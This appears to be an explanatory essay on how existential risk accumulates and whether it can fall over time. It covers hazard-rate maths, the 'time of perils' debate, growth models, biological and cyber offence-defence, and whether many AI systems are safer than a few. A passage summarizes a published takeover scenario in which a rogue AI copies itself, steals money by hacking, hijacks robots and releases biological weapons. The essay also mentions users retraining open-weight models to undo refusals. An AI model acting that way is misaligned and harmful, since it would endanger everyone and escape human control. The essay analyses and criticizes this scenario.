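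Nielsen also changed his mind about what makes a recipe ruinous. He first thought it depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology, but he now thinks it also depends on the surroundings. For example, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it, and fire is much less dangerous to a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes.

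## The argument that the danger can fall faster than it accumulates

A society with firefighters and building codes is safer than one without them, even though anybody can still strike a match. If other dangers can be reduced in the same way, the yearly risk of catastrophe would fall over time. If it falls fast enough, civilization might face some risk every year forever without catastrophe ever becoming certain.

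### Finite and infinite totals

The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated by then. This chance shrinks to zero if H(t) grows without limit, but levels off above zero if H(t) levels off at a finite total. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) therefore treats a finite total as the condition for long-run survival, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer forever.

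Even that may not be enough if the improvement is too slow. The table compares three hazard rates that all start at 1% a year. One stays constant, one halves every ten years, and one follows the formula 0.01/(1 + t/10), so it falls to half its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty and a quarter after thirty.

| Years elapsed | Constant | Halves every ten years | 0.01/(1 + t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
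| 10 | 9.5% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 13.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 13.4% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 13.4% | 50% |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | 13.4% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% | 13.4% | 100% |

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, each decade adds half as much as the one before, and the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.144 (the starting rate times the halving time, divided by ln 2). The chance of catastrophe over all time is therefore about 13%, almost all of it in the first century. A slower decline raises that chance to 51% if the halving time is fifty years and 76% if it is a hundred.

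The hazard in the last column also falls towards zero, but the accumulated total is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which has no upper limit. In the long run, every tenfold increase in elapsed time removes about a fifth of the remaining chance of survival. Catastrophe is eventually certain, but its probability would take about 10^21 years to reach 99%. Over the next thousand years, this hazard is far less dangerous than a constant one. A slightly steeper decline would make the total finite. If we square the denominator, the hazard adds up to 0.1 over all time, which gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

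No real hazard is likely to fall all the way to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural disasters and cite an estimate that the annual chance of these causing human extinction is below one in 870,000. At that rate, the cumulative chance of extinction would reach one half after about 600,000 years. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a blog essay, calculates that a risk of one in 100,000 per thousand years leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. So the practical question is whether the hazard can fall to a very low level fairly soon and stay there. The hazard itself has to fall, not just people's estimate of it, which may drop merely because they have survived so far.

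### When access keeps spreading

With n holders of a dangerous technology, each with a small chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the hazard rate is np. Suppose that the number of holders doubles every two years. For the hazard to keep shrinking at a steady rate, p must halve in less than two years. If the hazard again starts at 1% a year, the outcome is very sensitive to the difference:

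| Time for p to halve | What happens to the hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | Halves every 6 years | 8% over all time |
| 2 years | Stays at 1% a year | 50% within 69 years, certain in the end |
| 3 years | Doubles every 6 years | 50% within 19 years |

To make the hazard halve every ten years, as in the earlier example, p would have to halve every 20 months.

Access can spread only until everyone has it. Going from 1,000 holders to eight billion takes 23 doublings, or 46 years, and after that any steady decline in p lowers the hazard. But if p halved only every three years, the hazard would by then be about 200 times its starting value, and the decline would probably come too late. If p halved every 20 months, the average holder would by then be about 200 million times less dangerous than at the start. Most of that reduction would have to come from better defences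 that lower the success rate of attacks, unless later holders were also far less inclined to attack than the early ones.

### The time of perils

People who expect the danger to pass often call the present a "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad, who examines the idea critically in *High risk, low reward*, notes that people usually credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined many planets where intelligent beings discover science and soon gain the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what they do with it and survive, while others perish.

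In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. If every century carried that risk, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 16%. Ord thinks the risk can fall because, following Sagan, he attributes it more to a lack of wisdom than to an excess of technology. Derek Parfit had earlier argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all future lives. If the danger is temporary, there could be very many of those lives, which makes it more important to survive the next few centuries.

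Bostrom's framework also allows for an end to the danger, because he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his story of easily made atomic bombs, the vulnerability opens when someone discovers the simple method. It closes when people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost, or when civilization loses the technology to make the bombs. If no protection is possible and nobody forgets how to build the weapon, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Even then, Bostrom thinks that stronger policing or global governance could stabilize it. He and the defenders of the time of perils therefore disagree mainly about whether the hazard would fall without such drastic changes.

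### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Sagan and Ord place their hopes in wisdom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an economic mechanism that works even if people care little about the distant future. They imagine a planner who decides each year how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety, whether by banning risky products or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

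constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which sets the maximum possible consumption, and x is the share that people actually consume. Better technology raises the hazard and a smaller x lowers it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x falls by half, so the hazard is multiplied by 2 from the technology and by 1/4 from the extra safety. It ends up at half its former level. This works because β is greater than α. Otherwise, even spending all the gains from progress on safety could not reduce the hazard, and nothing short of consumption falling towards zero would prevent eventual catastrophe.

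A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so the planner at first spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable and people have more to lose, so the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution and income.

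Whether the fall is fast enough depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. The planner balances the benefit of consuming 1% more against the harm from raising the hazard by 1%, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilization's future. When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard has to shrink to keep the balance.

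The three kinds of hazard in the first table all reappear here. The hazard settles at a constant level if γ is below 1, falls in proportion to 1/t if γ equals 1, and eventually falls exponentially if γ is above 1. Long-run survival is possible only in the last case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. But economists estimate γ from choices people make at today's incomes, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply it to societies far richer than any that have existed.

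In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around 2050, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. That corresponds to a total future hazard of 0.43, only about 0.03 of which comes before the peak. The rest comes afterwards because the hazard declines slowly, eventually by about 0.4% a year, and takes some 170 years to halve. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters to give today's hazard a commonly cited value and to place the peak around 2050.

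### Whether to speed up or slow down

If danger depends on the level of technology, the total hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across levels. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Spending fifty years at a level with a hazard of 0.1% a year adds 0.05 to the total, while spending 25 years there adds 0.025. Faster progress can therefore raise next year's hazard and still lower the chance that catastrophe ever happens. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology today raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

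If technology stagnates permanently, by contrast, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world sent back to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe. Even continued growth might be too slow. With the simulation's parameters, technology that grew as a power of time instead of exponentially would have to grow faster than t^5 to keep the total hazard finite.

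These results assume that progress speeds up in every area at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology while safety improves on a schedule that technology does not affect. In that case, speeding up technology can turn a finite total into an infinite one.

The results also change if the danger comes from making new discoveries, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Their example is Bostrom's urn. If every ball carries the same chance of disaster, drawing them faster brings the danger forward without changing the total, and stopping altogether is safest. If hurried experiments are more dangerous than unhurried ones, speed increases the total danger. A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes in its abstract that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive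 and "may easily be high".

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this as a case against slowing down at all, since "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". But the result concerns permanent stagnation, so it gives little reason to reject a temporary pause. At the simulation's hazard of 0.1% a year, a five-year pause would add 0.005 to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. What people learned during the pause would offset that increase if it cut all later hazard by a little over 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their paper is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model earlier regulation is one of the main benefits of growth.

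*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this trade-off to the development of advanced AI. Slower research means more months of risk at each level of capability, but safety research in those months reduces all later hazard. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous each level is and how much a month of safety research achieves, both factual questions. The paper starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is an accumulated hazard of ln 4. Halving the hazard throughout would reduce that chance to 50%.

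### A perilous period in biology

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, models a narrower time of perils, which begins when scientific advances cause a sudden jump in the annual risk of a biological catastrophe, mainly from terrorists who design new viruses. Speeding up science makes this jump happen sooner, along with improvements in health and income. Clancy finds that the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers cannot end civilization and kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year on average, or about 12 million people in a population of eight billion.

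To estimate the danger, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events, and half were experts on the risks. They estimated the chance that, by each of several dates, an epidemic would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median answers convert to roughly the following average annual hazard rates.

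| Cause and period | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| Engineered pathogen, 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Other pathogen, 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| Other pathogen, 2050–2100 | 0.04% | 0.07% |

The experts' answers imply that the hazard from engineered pathogens will fall about sevenfold after 2050, which would make the time of perils temporary. They also imply a threefold fall for other pathogens, perhaps because the experts expect better defences against pandemics in general. But people often fail to raise their estimates enough when a question covers a longer period, and that would produce the same pattern. The superforecasters' answers imply almost no fall.

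The forecasts of annual deaths are well below Clancy's limit, so the case against faster science depends on the chance of extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts put this chance about 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. With the experts' figures, in one version of the model, it is better not to speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that.

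Clancy also considers that science may eventually end the danger, in which case faster progress could shorten it. Whether it does depends largely on where the protection comes from. If AI research produces the defences on its own schedule while university biologists discover the means of attack, speeding up biology by a year would start the danger a year earlier without ending it any sooner.

### How steep the fall would have to be

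Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that people who think existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also believe the risk will soon fall to a very low level. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe in this century gains little.

The argument depends on how long the perils last and how low the risk falls afterwards. At 20% per century, the chance of getting through is 64% if the perils last two centuries, 11% if they last ten, and about one in 70,000 if they last fifty. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die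 anyway. If the risk after the perils were 1% per century, survival would last only about 100 more centuries on average. At 0.1% it would last about 1,000, but the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold from its starting level.

Thorstad finds little evidence for a change on that scale. If the danger is high because new technologies are so destructive, later, more powerful technologies should make it higher still. He finds the appeal to wisdom too vague to show otherwise. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a united world would have less than seven times as much at stake as either country has now. Governments can give future generations a stronger voice, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

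Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best for a time of perils, but he has several objections to it. He was responding to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption was the source of the danger. One of his objections is that pathogens and advanced AI are dangerous because of technology, not because of how much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model is robust to his criticism. They have answered at least this objection, because technology raises the hazard directly in the newer model.

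Safety measures can still create new dangers. A system that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it, and Ord considers research on such systems a bad idea for this reason. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, more spending on safety always lowers the hazard. A participant in the forum discussion of *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, but had not checked, that Aschenbrenner's original result came mainly from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and quickly. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in his abstract that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

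The most serious difficulty is that no single planner governs the world. Safety from global catastrophe benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the original model, argued that rich countries would still build dangerous weapons if they feared conquest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, although they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

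There is some evidence that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Clancy points to the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, so it is weaker evidence of how much countries will spend to protect everyone else.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) also suspects that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer", and looks to space settlement for one. Sotos treats each inhabited planet as a separate civilization with its own attackers. If each of three planets independently had a 20% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all three in that century would be 0.8%. But Sotos expects civilizations to develop dangerous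 biotechnology well before they can settle other planets, so settlement would offer no protection during the first and possibly worst part of the time of perils.

### Whether defences can catch up

Sotos considers the objection that someone would eventually invent a defence, and replies mainly that new dangers can arrive one after another. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, civilization could remain vulnerable for a million years even if every defence works. Influenza A has about 14,000 genetic letters, so some 880 million variants differ from it by two letters, although only a tiny fraction would behave differently enough to matter.

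The total hazard can stay finite even if new dangers keep appearing. Each danger adds its annual hazard multiplied by the number of years before defenders counter it. If every new danger adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. But if each adds half as much as the last, because defenders respond faster or attacks succeed less often, the total is only twice what the first danger added. Sotos's million-year example therefore shows only that the hazard might not fall. It also assumes that every attack needs its own defence, whereas filtering the air in buildings could protect people from many airborne germs without anyone having to identify them first.

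Sotos's point about deployment is harder to answer. Unless people can be vaccinated in advance, responders must detect the attack, identify the germ, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. If finding a remedy takes one year and delivering it takes three more, the danger lasts four times as long as the research. Regulators approved Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but more than a million people had already died. Governments must also decide to act in time, and he notes that attackers could target their decision-making.

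People might sometimes refuse an available defence. Sotos imagines hospitals that treat cancer with engineered viruses. Vaccination against those viruses would also stop the treatment from working, so patients would have a reason to decline the vaccine. If a million hospital workers could turn such viruses into a weapon, each worker's annual chance of doing so would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% over ten years.

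Sotos also argues that defence against some attacks may be impossible in principle. All known life adjusts the activity of its genes to its surroundings, and an attack that exploited this ability might be unstoppable unless the ability were removed. If even one such attack existed and remained within reach of many people, improvements elsewhere could not keep the total hazard finite. The only remaining protection would be to keep people from attempting it.

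For dangers that do have a defence, Sotos suggests comparing the time needed to build it with the time the accumulated risk of catastrophe takes to reach 1%. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the risk reaches 1% in about ten years. A defence that took thirty years to develop and deploy would arrive after the risk had reached about 3%, while one that was ready before the technology spread could avoid most of that risk.

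## Whether many AI systems are safer than a few

AI systems may end up doing much of the work of building defences before dangerous technologies spread, but they may also carry out attacks. If many people have powerful AI, there are more chances for a system to go wrong, but there are also more systems that could repair software, detect new germs and stop the systems that misbehave. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, expects good AI systems to keep bad ones in check. Others would rather keep the most dangerous systems in a few hands. Which approach is safer depends largely on how many systems have to go wrong before the rest can no longer contain them.

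### One failure or a majority

Suppose that each AI system has a 10% chance of going wrong, either because its developers lose control of it or because somebody uses it to do harm. With a single system, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If there are 11 independent systems and one bad one is enough for a catastrophe, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^11, or 69%. But if the good systems can contain the bad ones as long as they are in the majority, a catastrophe requires at least six failures, and the chance is 0.03%.

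| Number of systems | At least one goes wrong | A majority go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

Having many systems can be safer than having one even if it takes well under a majority of them to cause a catastrophe. Among 11 systems, the chance that at least two go wrong is 30%, and the chance that at least three do is 9%. So if it takes three bad systems to cause a catastrophe, having 11 is slightly safer than having one.

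The low figures in the last column hold only if each system is more likely to work safely than to fail, and if the failures are independent. If each system had a 60% chance of failing, a majority of the 11 would fail 75% of the time. If all 11 always fail or succeed together, perhaps because their developers used the same flawed training method, the chance is 10% in both columns and the extra systems make no difference.

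Comparing the number of good and bad systems also assumes that the systems are equally powerful and that power decides the outcome. Ten weak systems may be unable to restrain one strong one. Even ten strong ones might not help if the bad system only needs to release a pathogen, since a majority of good systems does not by itself stop a pathogen from spreading.

### The case for many systems

In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay on the promise and dangers of technology. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, it won praise from two camps that were otherwise at odds over AI. *Defensive Accelerationism*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue about the essay, summarizes it as proposing that people build defensive technologies to keep a decentralized society safe, instead of giving governments control of AI so that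 they can protect everyone.

Buterin calls this philosophy "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that protective technologies should advance faster than destructive ones. He illustrates the philosophy in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it from a single breath. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Meanwhile, air filters in buildings slow the spread. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to bring the average number of new infections per case below one, and the outbreak is over in two months.

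These measures would make any attack with an airborne germ less likely to succeed. Unlike Bostrom's preventive policing, they do not require anyone to find the attacker first.

Buterin also argues that "the center is often itself the source of risk". In his main example, Covid, governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He thinks the military is the most likely culprit if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) ever causes a disaster, and that a government's safety rules would normally exempt its own military.

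These examples show that central authorities make serious mistakes, but they do not show that many independent actors would make fewer. If the pandemic began in a laboratory, it supports both sides, because governments paid for the research and a single accident in one of many laboratories was enough to cause it.

Some people who want AI to be widely available rely more on a balance of power than on new defences. They hope that if many companies and individuals develop AI, no system will become much stronger than the others. Buterin worries that this balance would not last, because the strongest system might improve itself and pull ahead. He has seen in Ethereum how much work a balance takes. The most popular version of the network's software once ran on more than 70% of the computers that secure it, and that share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it.

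He is equally doubtful about a monopoly, and so are many of his followers. He ran nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather have a single organization control highly advanced AI for a decade or have everyone wait ten years for it. The organization was a company, a government or an international body. In all nine polls, a majority preferred to wait. His followers don't represent the public, but the result suggests that even people who like technology distrust whoever would be in charge.

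Buterin's case for many AI systems depends on lowering the success rate of attacks. If attacking is easier than defending, he expects a constant risk that a catastrophe will happen or that somebody will offer protection and then stay in power permanently. He criticizes people who want decentralized progress but pay too little attention to defence.

He found the objection that there may not be time most convincing. Critics in the AI safety community told him that building all these defences might take fifty years, whereas AI that matches people might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. If so, somebody has to slow down the dangerous work as well as speed up defence.

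In reply, Buterin considers making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. He would start with users, because they decide what a system does, but many could not pay for a catastrophe, so he adds the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over. A laboratory or power company would then have a strong reason to secure its machines, which would make attacks less likely to succeed. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

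### The case for a few systems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks the other side's question in a post titled *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that in some fields no defence is likely to be good enough. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

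They put biological weapons in the restricted category because cures take a long time to develop, many viruses still have none, and a germ multiplies while researchers look for one. They argue that power grids and water systems have a similar weakness. Operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years or even decades, because they cannot stop the machinery for repairs or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, so the defenders have to deal with all of them.

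The United States tried to reverse this kind of disadvantage during the Cold War with its Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to make nuclear arsenals obsolete by intercepting incoming missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impenetrable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy investment.

The paper also describes how a single AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In its scenario, someone tells a capable system without safeguards to survive and spread. The system copies itself to several data centres and steals money by hacking, as North Korea has done. It then takes over humanoid robots, uses them to release several biological weapons, and slowly rebuilds the infrastructure under its own control. The paper acknowledges that ChaosGPT, a program whose user instructed it to cause harm, achieved nothing of the kind.

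The scenario assumes that biological weapons are easy to make and that robots are common and easy to hack. It also includes no other AI systems trying to stop the first one, and LeCun would presumably object that there would be many. To answer him, one would have to show that the rogue system could finish the attack before the others noticed, or that they could not stop it even if they did. The second might be true of a contagious disease, but it would be harder to show for a slow campaign of hacking and theft.

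To keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence recording who receives each chip, and inspectors would check that the recipients still had them. The chips could report their location and stop working if someone smuggled them abroad. Companies would protect their models from theft and train them to refuse requests for help with weapons.

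This might keep the number of holders small for a while, but training capable models is getting cheaper. Buterin points out that a bill California considered in 2024 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of leading quality for only $6 million. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by pointing to a correlation above 95% between computing power and performance. That is a good reason to expect the owners of the most chips to stay ahead, but others could still reach the level at which a system becomes dangerous later on.

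Hendrycks and colleagues do not use "few" to mean one. They reject the idea of a secret national project to build superintelligence, because it would be easy to see from space and rivals would sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They think the great powers can deter one another from such projects and that all of them have an interest in keeping the technology from terrorists.

### How fast attacks have to become less successful

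Both positions depend on how the success rate of attacks changes as AI spreads. Let q be the chance that a given system attacks in a given year, whether it acts by itself or on someone's instructions, and write s(n) for the success rate in a world with n systems. As long as the total is small, the risk per year is about

n × q × s(n)

If the number of systems, n, rises tenfold, so does the number of attacks. The total risk then falls only if the success rate, s, drops to less than a tenth of what it was. More generally, adding systems makes the world safer only if s falls faster than 1/n.

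Suppose there are 10 systems, each with a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, and half of all attacks succeed. The risk of catastrophe is then about 5% a year. The table shows what happens if the number of systems grows to 1,000.

| How s changes as n grows | Success rate at n = 1,000 | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50% | 99% |
| Falls as 1/√n | 5% | 39% |
| Falls as 1/n | 0.5% | 5% |
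| Falls as 1/n² | 0.005% | 0.05% |

When s falls as 1/√n, each attack is ten times less likely to succeed, but the yearly risk is still about eight times higher because there are a hundred times as many attacks.

At q = 1%, defenders outnumber attackers by 99 to one, whether there are 100 systems or 100,000. This majority does not guarantee that the defenders win, and adding more systems helps only if they can combine against each attacker while the attackers act separately.

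Even if defenders combine, having more systems may not reduce the total risk. Economists sometimes model a conflict by setting each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If one attacker faces n − 1 defenders of equal strength, its chance of success, s, is 1/n. If each system has a chance q of attacking, the total risk is n × q × 1/n = q, so 1,000 systems are as dangerous as one. Adding systems lowers the risk only if the larger side's chance of winning is greater than its share of the effort. For example, if a side with ten times its opponent's effort were a hundred times more likely to win, s would fall roughly as 1/n².

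Defenders could also do better if each had a separate chance of stopping an attack, as when any of several neighbours might notice a burglar. Suppose that each system has a 1% chance of catching a given attack, so that s, the chance that the attack gets past all of them, is 0.99^n. With q again at 1%, the risk rises from 9% a year with 10 systems to 31% with 100, then falls to 0.04% with 1,000.

This favorable result depends on every attack being stoppable. If one attack in a thousand is of a kind that no system can catch, s can never fall below 0.001. A thousand systems then carry a risk of about 1% a year. With 100,000 systems there are 1,000 attacks a year, one of which on average is unstoppable, so the annual risk is 63%. Whether many systems are safer than a few therefore depends more on the worst kind of attack than on the average one.

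### What research on offence and defence can tell us

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study a closely related question, which is how an attacker's expected success changes when attacker and defender both invest more but the ratio between their investments stays fixed. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, growth in investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

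This is because attackers look for gaps. If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, an invader will go round it. Doubling the budget closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded.

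The same thing can happen with software, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately, with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
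|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

When neither side can find many flaws, the attacker usually has none to use. As both improve, the attacker finds many that the defender has missed. Near the bottom of the table, hardly any flaws are left. If AI makes both sides much better at searching, the long-run result may be good even though the transition is dangerous.

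This example is also encouraging about large numbers of attackers. When the defender finds 99.9% of flaws, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one remains. Even a million attackers could not have a joint chance of success above 9.5%, because the rest of the time there are no flaws to find. Their attempts are not independent, since they all depend on the same remaining flaws.

But Garfinkel and Dafoe examine growing investment by two sides, not a growing number of attackers, so their result does not give s(n). They also think the pattern may apply to defence against swarms of drones but probably not to missile defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) draws on their work to argue that in some fields even a defender with a better AI system may lose. For example, a very capable system for predicting how proteins behave might fail to find a cure for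 a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker system. The defender's lead also shrinks if AI in a field approaches the best possible performance, and the outcome then depends on whether the field naturally favours attack or defence.

Even in cybersecurity, finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody repairs it. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the Chrome web browser, which receives frequent updates, with the old software in power stations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about companies. Some pay heavily for the latest defences, while others lag behind. Garfinkel and Dafoe's encouraging finding about high investment helps only if companies actually invest. An attacker who can choose among targets will pick the poorly defended ones, so the average level of protection is a poor guide to the risk.

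Attackers may also use AI against the defences themselves. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of offensive AI increases insecurity with how much an extra unit of defensive AI reduces it. In this model, offensive AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect grows with the amount of defensive AI in use, so a comparison made at the start of the arms race, before any defensive AI has been deployed, would miss it.

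*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models how a defender should spend its money when it must move first and the attacker can respond. When attacks are very cheap, as they might be if everybody had capable AI, the best plan is to spend nothing extra on discovering flaws and focus on responding faster. Compared with the results for a defender who can improve only discovery, this plan cuts the expected time that the system is compromised from 0.79 to 0.30, in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the defender should invest in both discovery and response, but the chance of a compromise is still 58%.

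A company can accept a plan like this because it can restore its systems after a breach. But if one successful attack is enough to end civilization, responding quickly afterwards is useless, and a defence that works 58% of the time would almost certainly fail against many attackers. Good results in cyber defence are therefore weaker evidence about defence against pathogens than they may appear. They are more relevant to attacks that take time and many steps, which defenders can interrupt before they are complete.

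*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the incentive to attack, the damage done, and the difficulty of attacking. It concludes that deciding whether the balance favours attackers or defenders is probably not very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. This is sensible advice for someone working on defences, but someone deciding whether to give a powerful system to a million people has to consider which side it would favour, because the answer determines whether doing so makes the world safer.

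### When well-meaning people add to the risk

Like attackers and faulty systems, people with good intentions can add draws. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could start a project that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody and is likely to be mistaken.

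The philosopher Armstrong (2016) applies this to cooling the planet by releasing sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Any country could do this cheaply, so it would probably begin when the most enthusiastic country decided that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Most cities could probably afford it too. If each could decide for itself, at least one would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

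Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do one unit of net harm. Several well-meaning, careful developers each estimate its net value and release it if their estimate is above zero. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would release the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it rises to 58% with five developers, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

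Armstrong explains that actors in this position should lower their estimates of a project's benefit. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar, because the highest bid often comes from the person who has most overestimated what the item is worth. In the example with ten developers, if each went ahead only when it estimated a benefit of at least 1.1 units, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as with one developer.

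Caution of this kind need not block many beneficial releases. If the release would do one unit of good, there is still a 99.8% chance that at least one of the ten developers will find it worthwhile under the stricter rule. But getting every developer to follow that rule is difficult. If only one of the ten keeps the old standard, the chance of a harmful release goes back up to 28%, and developers who compete for customers have an obvious reason to keep it.

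### Models that nobody can recall

The curse matters most when a decision is irreversible. A company that offers an AI model as an online service can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. It gives up this control if it makes the model open-weight, which means publishing the numbers that the model learned in training so that anyone can run a copy. The company cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain the model to do things it used to refuse, and Buterin regards the need to do this as only a small obstacle.

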